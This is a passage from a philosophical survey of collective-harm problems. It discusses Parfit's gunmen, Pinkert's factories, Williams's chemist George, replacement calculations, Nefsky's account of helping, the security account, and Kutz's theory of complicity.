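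Parfit gives a related puzzle about a man who is about to cross a desert. One enemy poisons the man's water bottle and another then punctures it, so he dies of thirst instead of poison. The second enemy caused the man to die of thirst, but Parfit denies that this is enough to make that enemy his killer. If it were, a doctor who saved a patient's life would also count as killing the patient, since she causes him to die later and of something else.

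Parfit came to think that neither gunman individually did wrong in the objective sense, but he treated blame as a separate question. On what he calls the Causal View, blame depends partly on the harm a person caused, while on the Kantian View it depends only on what the person intended and tried to do. Someone running upstairs because he has left a baby in the bath may feel that he doesn't yet know how badly he has behaved, because he doesn't know whether the baby has drowned. Parfit thinks we should distrust this feeling, and he accepts the Kantian View. If the two men fired at the same moment by coincidence, each attempted murder, and it would not be unjust to punish each as a successful murderer. An act consequentialist can agree that each acted wrongly in the subjective sense, because each had reason to believe that he was shortening a life.

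The case is harder if each man fires only because he believes the other is about to, since neither then expects his own shot to make things worse for the victim. If they agreed beforehand to fire together, Parfit places the wrong in the agreement. The victim's fate was still open when they made it, and by agreeing each man made it likely that the other would shoot. But members of a firing squad may have made no such agreement. Nor have most people who pollute a river or a city's air knowing that others will pollute it past the point where more makes any difference.

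### Refraining in case others refrain too

Parfit gives act consequentialists an argument for restraint that doesn't depend on how likely the others are to hold back. Suppose another gunman and I are aiming at the same person, and either shot would kill. If the other gunman fires, the victim dies whatever I do. If he doesn't, the victim lives only if I hold my fire too. So holding my fire can't make the outcome worse and might make it better, which game theorists call a dominant option. Parfit says an act consequentialist ought to refrain if there is "the slightest chance" that enough others will.

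If there is no chance at all, the argument gives no reason for restraint. Parfit then turns to the men's motives. They may be obeying orders, or each may want to spare the other the burden of being the only killer. Depending on the details, they may deserve blame for acting on such motives. An act consequentialist will still have no objection to either shot based on its effects.

The argument also works only if refraining requires no sacrifice from the agent, which is seldom true outside examples about gunmen. Parfit notes that if voting takes some trouble and too few people vote to secure the right result, each extra voter makes the outcome slightly worse. When restraint requires a sacrifice of size *c*, the agent has to know the chance *p* that it will prevent a harm of size *H*, because refraining is better in expectation only when *pH* > *c*.

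Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, describes a case in which one person's restraint would do serious harm. Ann and Ben own factories on opposite banks of a river, each with 100 workers, and another 100 people live by fishing downstream. The waste from either factory alone is enough to kill all the fish. If only one owner switches to clean production, that factory can't compete and closes. The table shows how many people keep their livelihoods.

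| | Ben pollutes | Ben produces cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Ann pollutes | 200 | 100 |
| Ann produces cleanly | 100 | 300 |

If a factory could stay in business as the only clean one, producing cleanly would be dominant for Ann, because switching would save the fish if Ben switched too and would otherwise change nothing. As things are, switching puts her workers' jobs at risk. If the chance that Ben will produce cleanly is *p*, Ann can expect to preserve 300*p* + 100(1 − *p*) livelihoods by producing cleanly and 100*p* + 200(1 − *p*) by polluting. Producing cleanly is better only if *p* is above 1/3. If Ann thinks there is a one in five chance that Ben will produce cleanly, she can expect to preserve 140 livelihoods by doing so herself and 180 by polluting.

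### What Ann would have done

Pinkert is most interested in a version where Ann and Ben each know that the other will pollute no matter what. Each then does best by polluting, which saves 100 jobs, yet together they leave 100 people without a livelihood for no good reason. He wants to find fault with what they do without saying that Ann should sacrifice her workers' jobs for fish that will die anyway.

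His solution is to judge people partly by what they would have done if others had behaved differently. Under what he calls Modally Robust Act Consequentialism, an agent ought to do what is best given how others actually act, and also be someone who would have done what was best however others had acted. Ann meets the first requirement but fails the second, because she would have polluted even if Ben had not. Pinkert takes this as a sign that she doesn't care properly about the people whose livelihoods are at stake. If she would have produced cleanly had Ben done so, she is blameless, although she still pollutes. In that case Ben acts wrongly even by ordinary act consequentialism, since by producing cleanly he would have led her to do the same.

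Pinkert proves that whenever a group of any size does worse than it could have, at least one member has violated the principle. The proof assumes that the members know what the others are doing and would still know it if the others did something else. This assumption fails when people choose at the same moment, because Ann can't match a decision she can't see. Pinkert thinks a chance to talk beforehand would solve this problem, since owners who both met his standard would agree to produce cleanly and keep the agreement.

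Forcehimes and Semrau (2015), in *The Difference We Make*, object that the two demands can conflict. Suppose a traveller can save nineteen children only by killing a twentieth, and the killing would leave her too damaged to act well in many other situations. She can't both do what is best now and remain someone who would do what is best in those other situations. Pinkert had tentatively suggested that other considerations can outweigh the demand on character, which would ease the conflict, but he set the suggestion aside for his main argument.

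Forcehimes and Semrau also ask how Ann and Ben became so stubborn. If each one's only excuse is the other's stubbornness, the excuses are circular. This objection is convincing if one of them decided first. If Ben had resolved to pollute while Ann was still willing to cooperate, his decision would have made the outcome worse, and an ordinary act consequentialist could condemn it without relying on Pinkert. The objection is less convincing if both decided at the same moment, because each decision may then have been the best response to the other.

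Even if Pinkert is right, he has not given Ann a reason to stop polluting, because he thinks she acts rightly and criticizes only her character. Someone who would gladly cooperate, but knows that nobody else will, can accept Pinkert's principle and keep polluting.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Ben's waste flows into the river whatever Ann does, but in cases of pre-emption the other person acts only if the first does not. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George is in poor health and can't find work, so his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George objects to such research, but the older man replies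 that if he refuses, the job will certainly go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and is likely to pursue the research with more zeal. The older man is making the offer partly because this rival alarms him.

Williams thinks a utilitarian has to tell George to accept the job, and has to find that answer obvious. Williams's own objection concerns George's integrity. The case for accepting is strong if we consider only the effects. Parfit's dominance argument doesn't support refusing, because George's refusal would lose his family a salary and leave the work to someone more dangerous.

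Venkatesh simplifies the case by supposing that the rival would do equivalent research. A shopper can rebut the claim that her purchase makes no difference by pointing to the chance that it will trigger a new order from the farm. George can't make a similar argument, because the research will go ahead whether or not he takes the job. The expected effect of his acceptance on the development of chemical weapons is therefore zero, and a correct calculation of expected value gives him no reason for restraint.

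Venkatesh thinks the same thing happens, at least in part, in many ordinary markets. Some governments cap total carbon emissions and make firms buy permits to emit. If I buy fewer carbon-intensive goods, my suppliers need fewer permits, and other firms buy the spare ones and emit the carbon instead. Some environmentalists respond by buying permits and leaving them unused, which does lower the total. Pre-emption could also occur without permits if people will eventually burn all the available fossil fuel, since somebody else would then burn whatever I save.

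Venkatesh's other example comes from the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of the clothing industry. Manufacturers in poor countries work on thin margins under pressure from larger exporters, which in turn depend on multinational companies. A manufacturer that improved conditions for its workers would lose business to a harsher rival, and so would a multinational that paid its suppliers enough to improve conditions. Like Ann, the more considerate firm would suffer a loss without preventing the harm. Venkatesh suggests that act consequentialists may need a political and collective solution, like Young's.

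### Partial replacement

Certain and exact replacement is a philosopher's stipulation. Venkatesh himself expects that a person who cuts her emissions by a tonne will lower the world's total by something less than a tonne, but probably not by nothing. Not all emissions require permits, and some fuel may stay in the ground. The simplest way to allow for this is

net harm = own harm × (1 − probability of replacement).

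If George's research would do 100 units of harm and there is a 90% chance that someone else would do the same research in his place, the net expected harm of his taking the job is 100 × (1 − 0.9) = 10 units. He still has a pro tanto reason to refuse, but it is only a tenth as strong as it would be if nobody could replace him. When other people would offset only part of the effect of an agent's restraint, the same calculation uses the fraction they offset instead of the probability. If they offset 60% of the carbon that a driver saved by staying at home, Broome's estimate of a dollar's harm from a drive in an SUV would fall to 40 cents.

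The formula assumes that the replacement would do exactly as much harm as the original agent, at the same time, and that the agent's choice influences nobody else. A fuller version drops these assumptions:

net harm = *H* − *rR* + *I*

*H* is the harm the agent does personally, *r* is the probability of replacement, and *R* is the harm the replacement would do. *I* is any further harm the agent causes by affecting what other people do. The table applies this to George, with *I* set to zero.

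| Replacement | Probability | Harm the replacement would do | Net harm if George accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and just like George | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| Likely and just like George | 90% | 100 | 10 |
| Likely, but starts late and does less | 90% | 90 | 19 |
| Likely and more reckless | 90% | 120 | −8 |

In the last row, refusing increases the expected harm. George's refusal has a 10% chance of preventing all the harm and a 90% chance of raising it from 100 units to 120. When the chance of replacement is 90%, refusing does more harm than good if the rival is more than about 11% more harmful than George. Venkatesh suggests in a footnote that the chance of nobody taking the job and the chance of someone more dangerous taking it might cancel out.

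A late start reduces the harm only if it prevents some of the research. If the laboratory finishes a year later, George's refusal has postponed the harm, which may be worth a good deal if people use the extra year to prepare. Venkatesh notes that slowing the pace of emissions may likewise reduce the damage from climate change, even if total emissions stay the same.

The last term, *I*, is easy to forget. If George accepts, the zealous rival may do harm elsewhere, which the older chemist doesn't mention. Suppose the rival would go to a different weapons laboratory and do 30 units of harm there, and George's acceptance raises the probability of this by 90 percentage points. That adds 27 units and changes the last row of the table from −8 to 19, so refusal is now better.

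People may also copy what George does. Williams grants that people often feel entitled to do what someone else has already done, but he thinks this depends on how public the act is and on the person's standing. George is an unknown graduate, and other chemists have probably already made up their minds about weapons work. Influence can matter more where one person's withdrawal makes the next person's more likely. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), course notes on Glover's essay, gives his example of a political party in decline. As the party loses votes, supporting it seems more pointless, so it loses more. Glover called such processes spirals, and an act that contributes to one can have a much larger effect than it seems.

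Williams complains that utilitarians accept flimsy guesses about remote effects when the guesses lead to a respectable conclusion, but would want much better evidence before doing something unconventional. His complaint is a fair warning to anyone who justifies refusing a job with a large estimate of how much the refusal will influence others. It applies equally to anyone who justifies taking the job with a confident estimate of how likely they are to be replaced if they refuse.

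### Grounds for expecting a replacement

George believes that he would be replaced on the word of the older chemist, who wants him to take the job. The older chemist claims both that someone else will fill the post and that this person would do more harm, but the existence of other applicants supports only the first claim. George could find out how long the laboratory's last vacancy stayed open and what happened when somebody last turned down an offer. If posts there often stay empty for a year, he should lower his estimate of *r* or allow for a longer delay.

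When replacement is very likely, a small error in estimating its probability can greatly distort the estimate of an act's net harm. Someone who thinks replacement is 99% likely when it is 90% likely will put the net harm at a tenth of its true value. People who stand to gain from the act have a motive to make this mistake, and they seldom discover it, because once they act, nobody finds out who would have replaced them.

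Markets sometimes provide better evidence that others would cause the harm anyway. In Pinkert's example, a rich warlord buys weapons for child soldiers. The number he buys depends on his strategy and on how many children he can recruit, and hardly at all on the price. If one dealer stops selling to him, the price may rise a little, but he buys just as many from the others. Pinkert thinks the same is true of dealers in highly addictive drugs. Similarly, if sellers of stolen goods or minerals from a war zone will supply the same amount at almost any price, a customer who stops buying may only leave more for other customers.

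Economists measure these responses as elasticities, the percentage by which the quantity bought or sold changes when the price changes by 1%. In a competitive market, if one small seller withdraws, the share of her sales that other sellers replace is roughly

*r* = *s* / (*s* + *d*),

where *s* is the elasticity of supply and *d* is the elasticity of demand, ignoring its minus sign. For the warlord, *d* is zero and replacement is complete. If *s* is 1 and *d* is 0.25, other sellers replace 80% of what she used to sell. If buyers respond to price as strongly as sellers do, the others replace only half. So the fact that a dealer has competitors doesn't by itself show that her withdrawal would be pointless. She also needs to know that her customers would pay more rather than buy less.

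Some people expect a replacement only because they expect others to reason as they do. Two chemists might both dislike weapons work, yet each be willing to take the post only because he is sure that the other will. Both predictions may be accurate, but only because each chemist has made the same prediction about the other. Forcehimes and Semrau found the same circularity in the case of the factories. If one chemist said openly that he would refuse, the other would lose his excuse, and the post might stay empty. George's rival, by contrast, wants the job for his own reasons. So an agent should ask why the supposed replacement would act, as well as whether he would.

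Pinkert also suggests that, besides being willing to stop selling if enough others did, an arms dealer should let the others know she is willing. She could sign a contract that binds her only if a certain number of them sign it too. The simplest way is to stop selling now. The warlord will get his weapons from someone else, so her withdrawal does no direct good, but it shows the other dealers that she would join them in cutting him off. Pinkert sketches this requirement but does not defend it. He admits that withdrawing could do more harm than good if the dealer's employees lost their jobs and the other dealers had no interest in cooperating. The contract avoids most of that risk because she loses no business unless enough competitors give it up too.

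## Helping to cause an outcome without making a difference to it

Most replies so far rely on some difference that a single act makes or might make. Nefsky instead rejects the third premise of the no-difference argument, because she thinks an act can make progress towards an outcome that would have been the same without it.

In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky gives the example of people planning to vote for Hillary Clinton against Donald Trump. Many of them think that each vote helps a little to elect Clinton. Nefsky doubts that they expect to cast the deciding vote, so they must have some other idea of how a vote helps. When someone points out that their vote won't change the result, they tend to talk about civic duty or self-expression instead. Nefsky thinks they were right to believe that each vote helps.

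### When an act can help

Nefsky allows that an act can contribute to an outcome without helping to bring it about. In one of her examples, a driver has paid for parking until six o'clock, when it becomes free, but she adds more money to the meter anyway. The police see a time later than six on the meter and don't give her a ticket. Her extra coins are part of the reason she doesn't get one, but they are wasted, because she was never going to get a ticket for having too little in the meter.

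James Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* quotes Nefsky's exact condition. Suppose that an act of *X*-ing could be part of what causes an outcome, *Y*. The act could help to bring about *Y* if and only if, when the agent acts, *Y* could still fail to happen "due, at least in part, to a lack of *X*-ing". Nefsky calls such an act non-superfluous. It must be possible that *Y* will occur, and also possible that it will fail to occur at least partly because there are too few acts of this kind.

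| Case | Could the good outcome fail for lack of such acts? | Could one more act help? |
|---|---|---|
| Drops of Water | Yes, if too few people add their pints | Yes |
| A cart that is already full | No | No |
| A cart that a reliable machine will top up | No | No |
| A meter paid up until parking is free | No | No |

Suppose donors are filling a cart with water for thirsty men. A pint poured in once the cart is full only makes it overflow. In a case that Nefsky calls Certain Water, a machine will fill whatever space the donors leave in the cart. The men may well drink one donor's pint, so her pint may be part of what relieves their thirst. But adding it could not help them, because they were going to get a full cart anyway.

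An act that could help may not actually do so. If an altruist adds her pint of water and too few others follow, the men stay thirsty and she has not helped them. She still had a reason to add it, because when she acted, it could have helped.

This reason depends on whether the total might fall short, not on whether it might fall short by exactly one pint, which would make her pint decisive. So the condition seems to give people a reason for restraint even in Hedden's case of infinitely many switches, where nobody has any chance of making things worse on their own. As long as too few people might leave their switches alone, leaving one alone could help to keep everyone out of hell.

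### Why the reason is not symbolic

Pouring water into the cart also expresses concern for the men, and some philosophers think this is reason enough to do it. Nefsky argues in her 2023 paper that this reason doesn't fit the problem. Someone could express the same concern by keeping her water and holding up a banner, which would do nothing for the men however many people did it. Pouring in a pint also expresses as much concern when a machine will top up the cart as when the men's relief depends on the donors, yet there should be more reason to give in the second case. Nefsky's condition explains this because it makes the reason depend on what the act could do towards the outcome, which is why she calls the reason instrumental.

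Jan Willem Wieland and van Oeveren have tried to do without instrumental reasons. They hold that anyone who adds to the relevant quantity, such as the water in the cart, participates in what the group achieves and has a reason to do so. Nefsky tests this with a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. Two starving hikers have no money. One passer-by has a $5 note, another has a $10 note and a third has only a quarter. The notes total $15, which buys three bars, and adding the quarter would not buy a fourth. On Wieland and van Oeveren's view, the third passer-by still has a moral reason to put the quarter in, which Nefsky finds implausible. Similarly, a rescuer who wades into a canal to save a man from someone else's plot to drown him raises the water imperceptibly, but this hardly makes her a participant in the plot.

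Nefsky concludes that adding to a quantity matters morally only if the addition could do some good or harm. She allows that participation and fairness may provide further reasons, but thinks these depend on an instrumental one.

### Machines in place of people

Fanciullo objects that Nefsky's condition gives the wrong answers when machines replace the other altruists. Suppose that a single mechanism will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none, and you are as confident that it will release them as you were that enough people would donate. Your pint seems pointless, because it will either join 9,999 others or be alone in the cart. Yet the men might stay thirsty for lack of water, so Nefsky's condition seems to imply that your pint could help.

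Nefsky could answer that her condition refers to a lack of *acts*, and a mechanism doesn't act. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 mechanisms, each of which might release one pint. If only acts count, you have no reason to add your pint, even though it would play the same causal role as before, with the same odds of success. You would have no reason even if everyone else on earth were in the desert and would die without the water.

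In Fanciullo's last case, the other 9,999 people don't care about the men and intend to keep their water, but they are standing on a slippery floor and may spill it into the cart. Fanciullo counts a spill as an unintentional act of adding water, so under Nefsky's condition you have a reason in this case but not in the one with the 9,999 mechanisms. He thinks the two cases are too similar for you to have a reason in only one of them.

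A defender of Nefsky could reply by counting separate pints, wherever they come from, instead of acts.

| What else might fill the cart | If only acts count | If any separate pint counts |
|---|---|---|
| 9,999 altruists | You have a reason | You have a reason |
| One mechanism with 9,999 pints | No reason | No reason |
| 9,999 mechanisms with a pint each | No reason | You have a reason |
| 9,999 people who may slip | You have a reason | You have a reason |

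With the single mechanism, the men can go thirsty only because one huge release is missing, and there are no other single pints for yours to join. The revised condition therefore still gives you no reason to help in that case, and it treats the other three cases alike. Fanciullo suspects that any reason to help depends on whether the others are willing to contribute if enough people do, so the reason would be weaker when they merely slip. But he admits that he sees little difference between that case and the original, so the case is weak evidence against the revised condition.

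### Asker's three tests

Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, turns Nefsky's criticisms of other views against her own. Asker draws three tests from them:

1. **Weightiness.** A minor pleasure or convenience should not easily outweigh the reason.
2. **Generalizability.** There should be a reason of this weight in all the cases that concern us, such as voting, emissions and buying meat.
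3. **Connectedness.** The reason should favour specifically the kind of act that would bring about the outcome if enough people did it.

Asker doesn't insist that these are the right tests, only that Nefsky's account fails them.

The account has the advantage of applying whether or not a case has a threshold. But Nefsky says that the strength of the reason depends on how serious the outcome is, how much the act could contribute to it and how unsettled it still is. The outcome in the Drops of Water depends mainly on what the donors do, whereas the closure of factory farms depends on much besides what shoppers do. A government could ban the farms without shoppers' help, and if shoppers stopped buying chicken, producers might find new markets or cheaper methods. One shopper therefore has a small chance of making a small contribution. Asker thinks the pleasure of eating chicken could outweigh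 this as easily as it could outweigh a small expected harm, which is Nefsky's complaint about the expected-value approach.

One reply is that the reason is strong by default, because every pint or forgone purchase brings the outcome a step closer, whatever happens later. Asker answers that a defender of expected value could equally say that every act with a chance of making a difference makes success more likely. If one reason is weaker because the chance is small, the other should be too.

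Nefsky could also accept that the reason is weak on any one occasion, since she thinks the obligation to drive less is imperfect. But unless weak reasons combine into a stronger one, it will be as hard to explain why Ms. Lavish should cut back on Nefsky's account as it is on expected value.

Asker's objection about connectedness concerns what counts as the same kind of act. If the kind is "adding a pint", someone who adds nine-tenths of a pint is doing something else. If it is "adding water", a single drop counts, but ten thousand people who each added one drop would give each man only a drop. An obvious reply is that the reason to give a pint is much stronger than the reason to give a drop. Asker grants that this answers much of the objection, but says that it still fails to single out the right kind of act. That test seems too strict to draw from Nefsky's work, because she says in the 2023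 paper that a view can allow a reason to add a single molecule if the reason to add a pint is substantially stronger.

The quarter in the vending machine is a harder case for Nefsky. While the other passers-by are still deciding, the hikers might go hungry because too few people put money in. If "putting money in" is the relevant kind of act, adding the quarter seems to meet her condition, though she thinks there is no reason to add it. She could exclude the quarter by describing the kind of act more narrowly, but then she needs a principle for choosing the description, and Asker says she lacks one.

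### Making a harm more secure

Another way to defend the reason is to look at how easily an outcome could have been different. Suppose that a hundred council members vote on whether to let a factory dump waste in a river, and the proposal passes if more than half support it. To defeat it, ten supporters would have had to switch sides if it passed by 60 to 40, and eleven if it passed by 61 to 39. The extra supporter makes no difference to the river, but she makes the harm more *secure*, meaning that more would have to change for it not to occur.

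Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022), in *Reasons for action*, base their account of reasons on this idea. They measure an outcome's security by how different things would have to be, at the time of the act, for the outcome to change. An outcome that doesn't occur has negative security, and the greater the change needed for it to occur, the lower its security. An agent has a reason to do one thing rather than another if she can do either and the first makes some better outcome more secure and some worse one less secure.

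In one example, three people each paint a boat with cheap toxic paint. The lake's ecosystem collapses if two or more of them use it. If you alone switch to the safe paint, the ecosystem still collapses, but only one more person, instead of two, would have to switch to save it. You therefore have a reason to switch, even though you know the other two won't.

To support this verdict, Gunnemyr and Touborg appeal to moral harmony, the principle that if everyone did what they had objective reason to do, the result would be the best they could achieve together. On this principle, when three people needlessly kill a lake, at least one of them must have failed to act on such a reason, and since their situations are alike, all of them must have. This argument will not persuade anyone who accepts Parfit's later view that the two gunmen together did wrong in the objective sense although neither did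 individually.

Gunnemyr and Touborg think their security account also avoids a mistake in Nefsky's. Suppose you and Sally are on a game show where you each win a million dollars if you both raise your hands or both keep them down. You can't see each other, and you both raise your hands. Keeping yours down could have helped if Sally had kept hers down too, so Nefsky's condition also gives you a reason to keep it down. On the security account you have no such reason, because Sally in fact raises her hand. Nefsky might reply that Sally's choice was still open when you made yours, but Gunnemyr and Touborg are concerned with objective reasons, which depend on what Sally in fact does.

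The security account does not require a threshold at which one pint relieves the men's thirst. Suppose that 6,000 others donate, that 9,000 or more pints would fully relieve the men's suffering, and that 1,000 or fewer would not relieve it at all.

| | You keep your pint | You add your pint |
|---|---|---|
| Pints in the cart | 6,000 | 6,001 |
| Further donors needed for full relief | 3,000 | 2,999 |
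| Donors who would have to hold back for suffering to continue unmitigated | 5,000 | 5,001 |

The figures of 9,000 and 1,000 are arbitrary, since "full relief" has no exact boundary. But wherever we reasonably draw the lines, your pint brings full relief one step closer and moves unmitigated suffering one step further away. Gunnemyr and Touborg compare this to an aeroplane that is clearly getting nearer to a cloud, even though the cloud has no sharp edge.

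They treat the blurred boundary as a matter of how we use words. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, a 2026 article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, extends the approach to cases where the world itself may be unsettled, so that there may be no fact about whether a given total is harmful or whether one more contribution plays a causal role. The article argues that agents still have pro tanto reasons not to make harm more secure. This would be an advantage over Nefsky's condition, which applies only to acts that could be part of the cause. If there is no fact about whether an act could be part of the cause, there may be no fact about whether it could help. Security requires only two clearly different outcomes, such as no current and full current on the torture machine, and a way to count the steps between them.

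### How strong a gain in security is

Gunnemyr and Touborg argue that there is a reason but do not address how strong it is. We might try to measure its strength by counting steps. There are 8,000 steps between 1,000 pints and 9,000, so each pint would get credit for 1/8,000 of the relief of ten thousand men, or a little more than one man's relief.

But this measure fails when some contributors are unnecessary. Suppose five rescuers come to save a hundred miners, four are enough, and none of them is going to leave. The fifth makes the rescue more secure, because two people would have to leave before the miners died, instead of one. Yet, as in Parfit's unneeded rescue, her reason to stay must be weaker than her reason to save one person elsewhere. Nefsky's view can explain this, because it implies that the fifth rescuer's reason to stay weakens as the outcome becomes more settled and disappears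 once it is certain.

If extra security matters because one of the rescuers might leave, it matters for its expected effect, and we can calculate how much in the usual way. But if it matters even when nobody will leave, we need another explanation. Gunnemyr and Touborg mention a possible parallel in the philosopher Philip Pettit's argument that a real friend would stand by you in harder times, even if those times never come. That is a good reason to value the friend, but if no rescuer leaves, it is less clear that the miners gain anything because the rescue would have succeeded without one of them.

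### Certain replacement

Nefsky regards George's choice about the weapons laboratory as a separate problem. If another chemist is certain to do the same research, the research is inevitable, so George could not help to prevent it by refusing. She grants that people may have a reason not to be a cause of an inevitable harm, but helping cannot explain that reason. She even feels that the last of Parfit's thousand torturers has some such reason not to turn up the current, although the full harm is inevitable by then.

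On the security account, whether George has a reason to refuse depends on which possibilities we consider. Gunnemyr and Touborg include every choice open to the people involved and normally hold everything else fixed. If we include the rival's choice, George's refusal makes the research less secure, because only the rival would have to act differently to stop it. If George accepts, both of them would have to act differently. So George has a reason to refuse even if the rival is certain to accept. If we hold the rival's choice fixed, the research happens whatever George does, and he has no such reason. The same is true if a machine will do the work in his place. Gunnemyr and Touborg prefer to include other people's choices because moral harmony requires it. However, they consider choices open at the time of the act, and the rival gets his offer only after George refuses.

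According to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, Hindriks has objected that a principle based on Gunnemyr and Touborg's account is too flexible and gives the wrong verdicts when other people are robustly unwilling to act. Gunnemyr and Touborg published a reply in 2024. On Hindriks's view, people are obliged to contribute only if the prospect of helping is good enough and they can raise the probability of success to an appropriate extent. George would meet neither condition if someone else were certain to take his place.

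In Williams's original story, the rival would also pursue the research with more zeal. The security account then also gives George a reason to accept the job, because his choice determines whether the milder or the more zealous research happens. Because the account has no measure of how strong each reason is, it cannot settle which should prevail.

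## Complicity, fairness and integrity

Even if George can't help prevent the weapons research by refusing the job, he may still want to refuse because he would be joining a wrongful project (complicity), because other chemists have made sacrifices to turn down such jobs (fairness), or because he believes that nobody should do this work (integrity). None of these reasons depends on how much his refusal would change.

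### The Dresden bombers

Christopher Kutz's main example of complicity is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which killed tens of thousands of civilians. According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, 8,000 men flew in a thousand planes, and just as many people would have died with 999 planes. Each man could therefore say that he had made no difference. In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action* (2000), Kutz warns that if people are responsible only for the effects they each produce, nobody is accountable for what they do together.

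Kutz's solution is the Complicity Principle, under which anyone who intentionally participates in a joint wrong is accountable for what the group does, whatever difference his own act makes. Someone participates when he acts intending to do his part in a shared project. If you fill a bucket with water so that we can build a sandcastle, you are taking part in building it, but not if you fill it to pour over my head. Each crewman flew to do his part in the raid, so he can say "we destroyed Dresden", though not "I destroyed Dresden". This makes him what Kutz calls an inclusive author of the raid.

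A person can be accountable in this sense without being at fault. Suppose you and I are having a picnic, and while I fetch the drinks you spread our blanket over a flower bed and ruin the flowers. I did nothing wrong, but Kutz thinks I owe the gardener some response, such as an apology, because the picnic was mine as well as yours. Levine would not accuse the individual crewmen of homicide, but he thinks there would be something morally defective about a crewman who said he didn't care what had happened, since he hadn't affected the number of dead.

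But the no-difference argument is about what to do beforehand, so an obligation to apologize afterwards doesn't answer it. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why inclusive authorship should make it wrong to take part. Kutz's defenders can reply that I had no reason to expect the damage to the flowers, whereas a bomber or a torturer knows what his group is about to do. Nefsky expects people to disagree about whether this is enough. Someone might accept that he will be an author of the harm but think this only obliges him to make amends. And if a torturer refrains only to avoid having to make amends, his reason concerns himself more than the victim.

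The reply is plausible when the harm is the purpose of the project, because anyone who joins adopts the harm as an aim. But then the reason for restraint depends on the agent's intention, and Nefsky describes a torturer whose intention is different. He is offered fifty dollars to turn the dial, and agrees only after working out that one more notch will make no difference to the victim's pain. He seems to intend to earn fifty dollars without harming anyone, so it is unclear whether he is participating in torture.

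Kutz considers similar excuses from employees. In one of his examples, discussed in Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, a pacifist named Miriam does research in a university laboratory. The Defense Department funds the work and will probably use it for weapons. Miriam says that she only works in the lab, but Kutz answers that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project. Pauer-Studer thinks he relies too much on psychology, since someone good at self-deception may easily keep her work and the weapons separate in her mind. She would ask instead whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the institution she works for. The torturer also seems to fail this test, because a man who operates a torture machine for people who want the victim tortured can't coherently describe his job as collecting fifty dollars.

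Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, denies that anyone can be complicit in a wrong without contributing causally to it. In his view, an accomplice differs from a principal wrongdoer because he makes his difference through what the principal does. This would be a serious objection to Kutz if the crewmen had caused nothing, but their bombs did start fires, even if fewer bombs would have killed as many people. Whether that is a causal contribution depends on whether a cause must be necessary for its effect, which is the question Parfit left open about the two gunmen.

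### Drivers and competing firms

People who pollute the air usually have no shared plan. In *Problematic Accountability*, another chapter of the same book, Kutz accepts that they are not intentional participants in a collective act of pollution, so the usual basis for his principle is missing. Nefsky suggests that Kutz could appeal instead to a collective project of limiting the damage. Drivers do not act together when they drive, but they would if they all drove less for that purpose, and perhaps they have a reason to take part. But if one person's driving less does nothing to limit the damage, it is hard to see how it could be that person's part in limiting it.

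Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, changes the principle instead. He thinks it is enough that a person *knowingly* contributes to a harm that many people cause together, whether or not they share a goal. This covers motorists, but Lawson also says that plants would easily absorb the carbon dioxide from one car, so a single driver does no harm. If that were true, it would be unclear what she knowingly contributes. If it is false, as the estimates of Broome and Spiekermann suggest, the small harm she does already gives her a reason to drive less.

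Levine describes another case that poses a problem for Lawson's principle. Nearly everyone speeds on the Washington Beltway, and people die as a result, but if one driver alone slowed down, she would make the road slightly more dangerous. If she speeds knowing that speeding traffic kills people, Lawson's principle seems to make her accountable for the deaths, yet she has a reason to keep up with the other cars. So even if she is accountable for a joint harm, it doesn't follow that she has a reason to stop doing what the others do.

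Competing firms are in the same position as the drivers. If five manufacturers agree to hide evidence that their product is dangerous, they share a plan, and Kutz's principle applies to all five. If each hides its own evidence because it fears losing customers to the other four, they have no joint project, and each would be glad to see the others fail. Kutz's principle still applies within each firm, because its employees work together.

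Employees need not all be equally accountable. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that Kutz's principle might allow us to blame any one crewman for the destruction of Dresden. Lawson answers with Kutz's example of a company that sells land mines. The vice-president for sales has to promote the mines, the engineer has to make them work, and the shipping clerk only has to get packages to the right address. Lawson thinks each is responsible to the extent that the job requires treating the company's goal as worth achieving for its own sake. He wants to apply this measure to harms that are merely foreseen, but it seems to assign hardly any responsibility to anyone for those harms, because driving to work, for example, doesn't require a motorist to treat a warmer climate as worth achieving.

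Complicity therefore gives people a strong reason for restraint if they share a plan to do something gravely wrong, and otherwise a weak and disputed one. Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, says only that an intentional participant is accountable "in some form", so his principle doesn't determine exactly what the reason outweighs. It seems to outweigh fifty dollars, and probably a good job. It is much less clear that a crewman should refuse to fly if he would be shot for refusing, or that a torturer should resign if he could use his position to help prisoners escape. A firm can have this reason too, since it can knowingly supply one part of another organization's wrongful project.

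### Doing one's share

A passenger who skips a three-dollar subway fare can say that paying it would make no difference to the trains. The usual answer is that she gets her ride only because other people pay, so she ought to pay too. Philosophers call her a free rider. She violates the principle that anyone who benefits from other people's sacrifices in a joint scheme owes a share of the cost.

Many collective harms don't involve free riding. If I keep my pint of water while others pour theirs into the cart for the thirsty men, I gain nothing from their generosity. The philosopher Garrett Cullity, whose view Nefsky examines, therefore starts with what the group ought to do. If together we ought to relieve the men's thirst, it is unfair of me to leave the work to the others. Similarly, if each torturer could earn fifty dollars by turning his dial, and most gave up the money to spare the victim,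 it would be unfair for one torturer to turn his dial and collect it.

Glover thought this kind of fairness was not worth caring about. When one man stops pushing a car up a hill, the others have to push harder, but my not voting does not add to other voters' burden. He compared people who complain about non-voters to the dog in the manger, which kept other animals from hay that it could not eat itself. Nefsky thinks this misses Cullity's point. The people who gave up their water can complain that I am relying on them to meet an obligation that is also mine, not that I am enjoying a drink as such.

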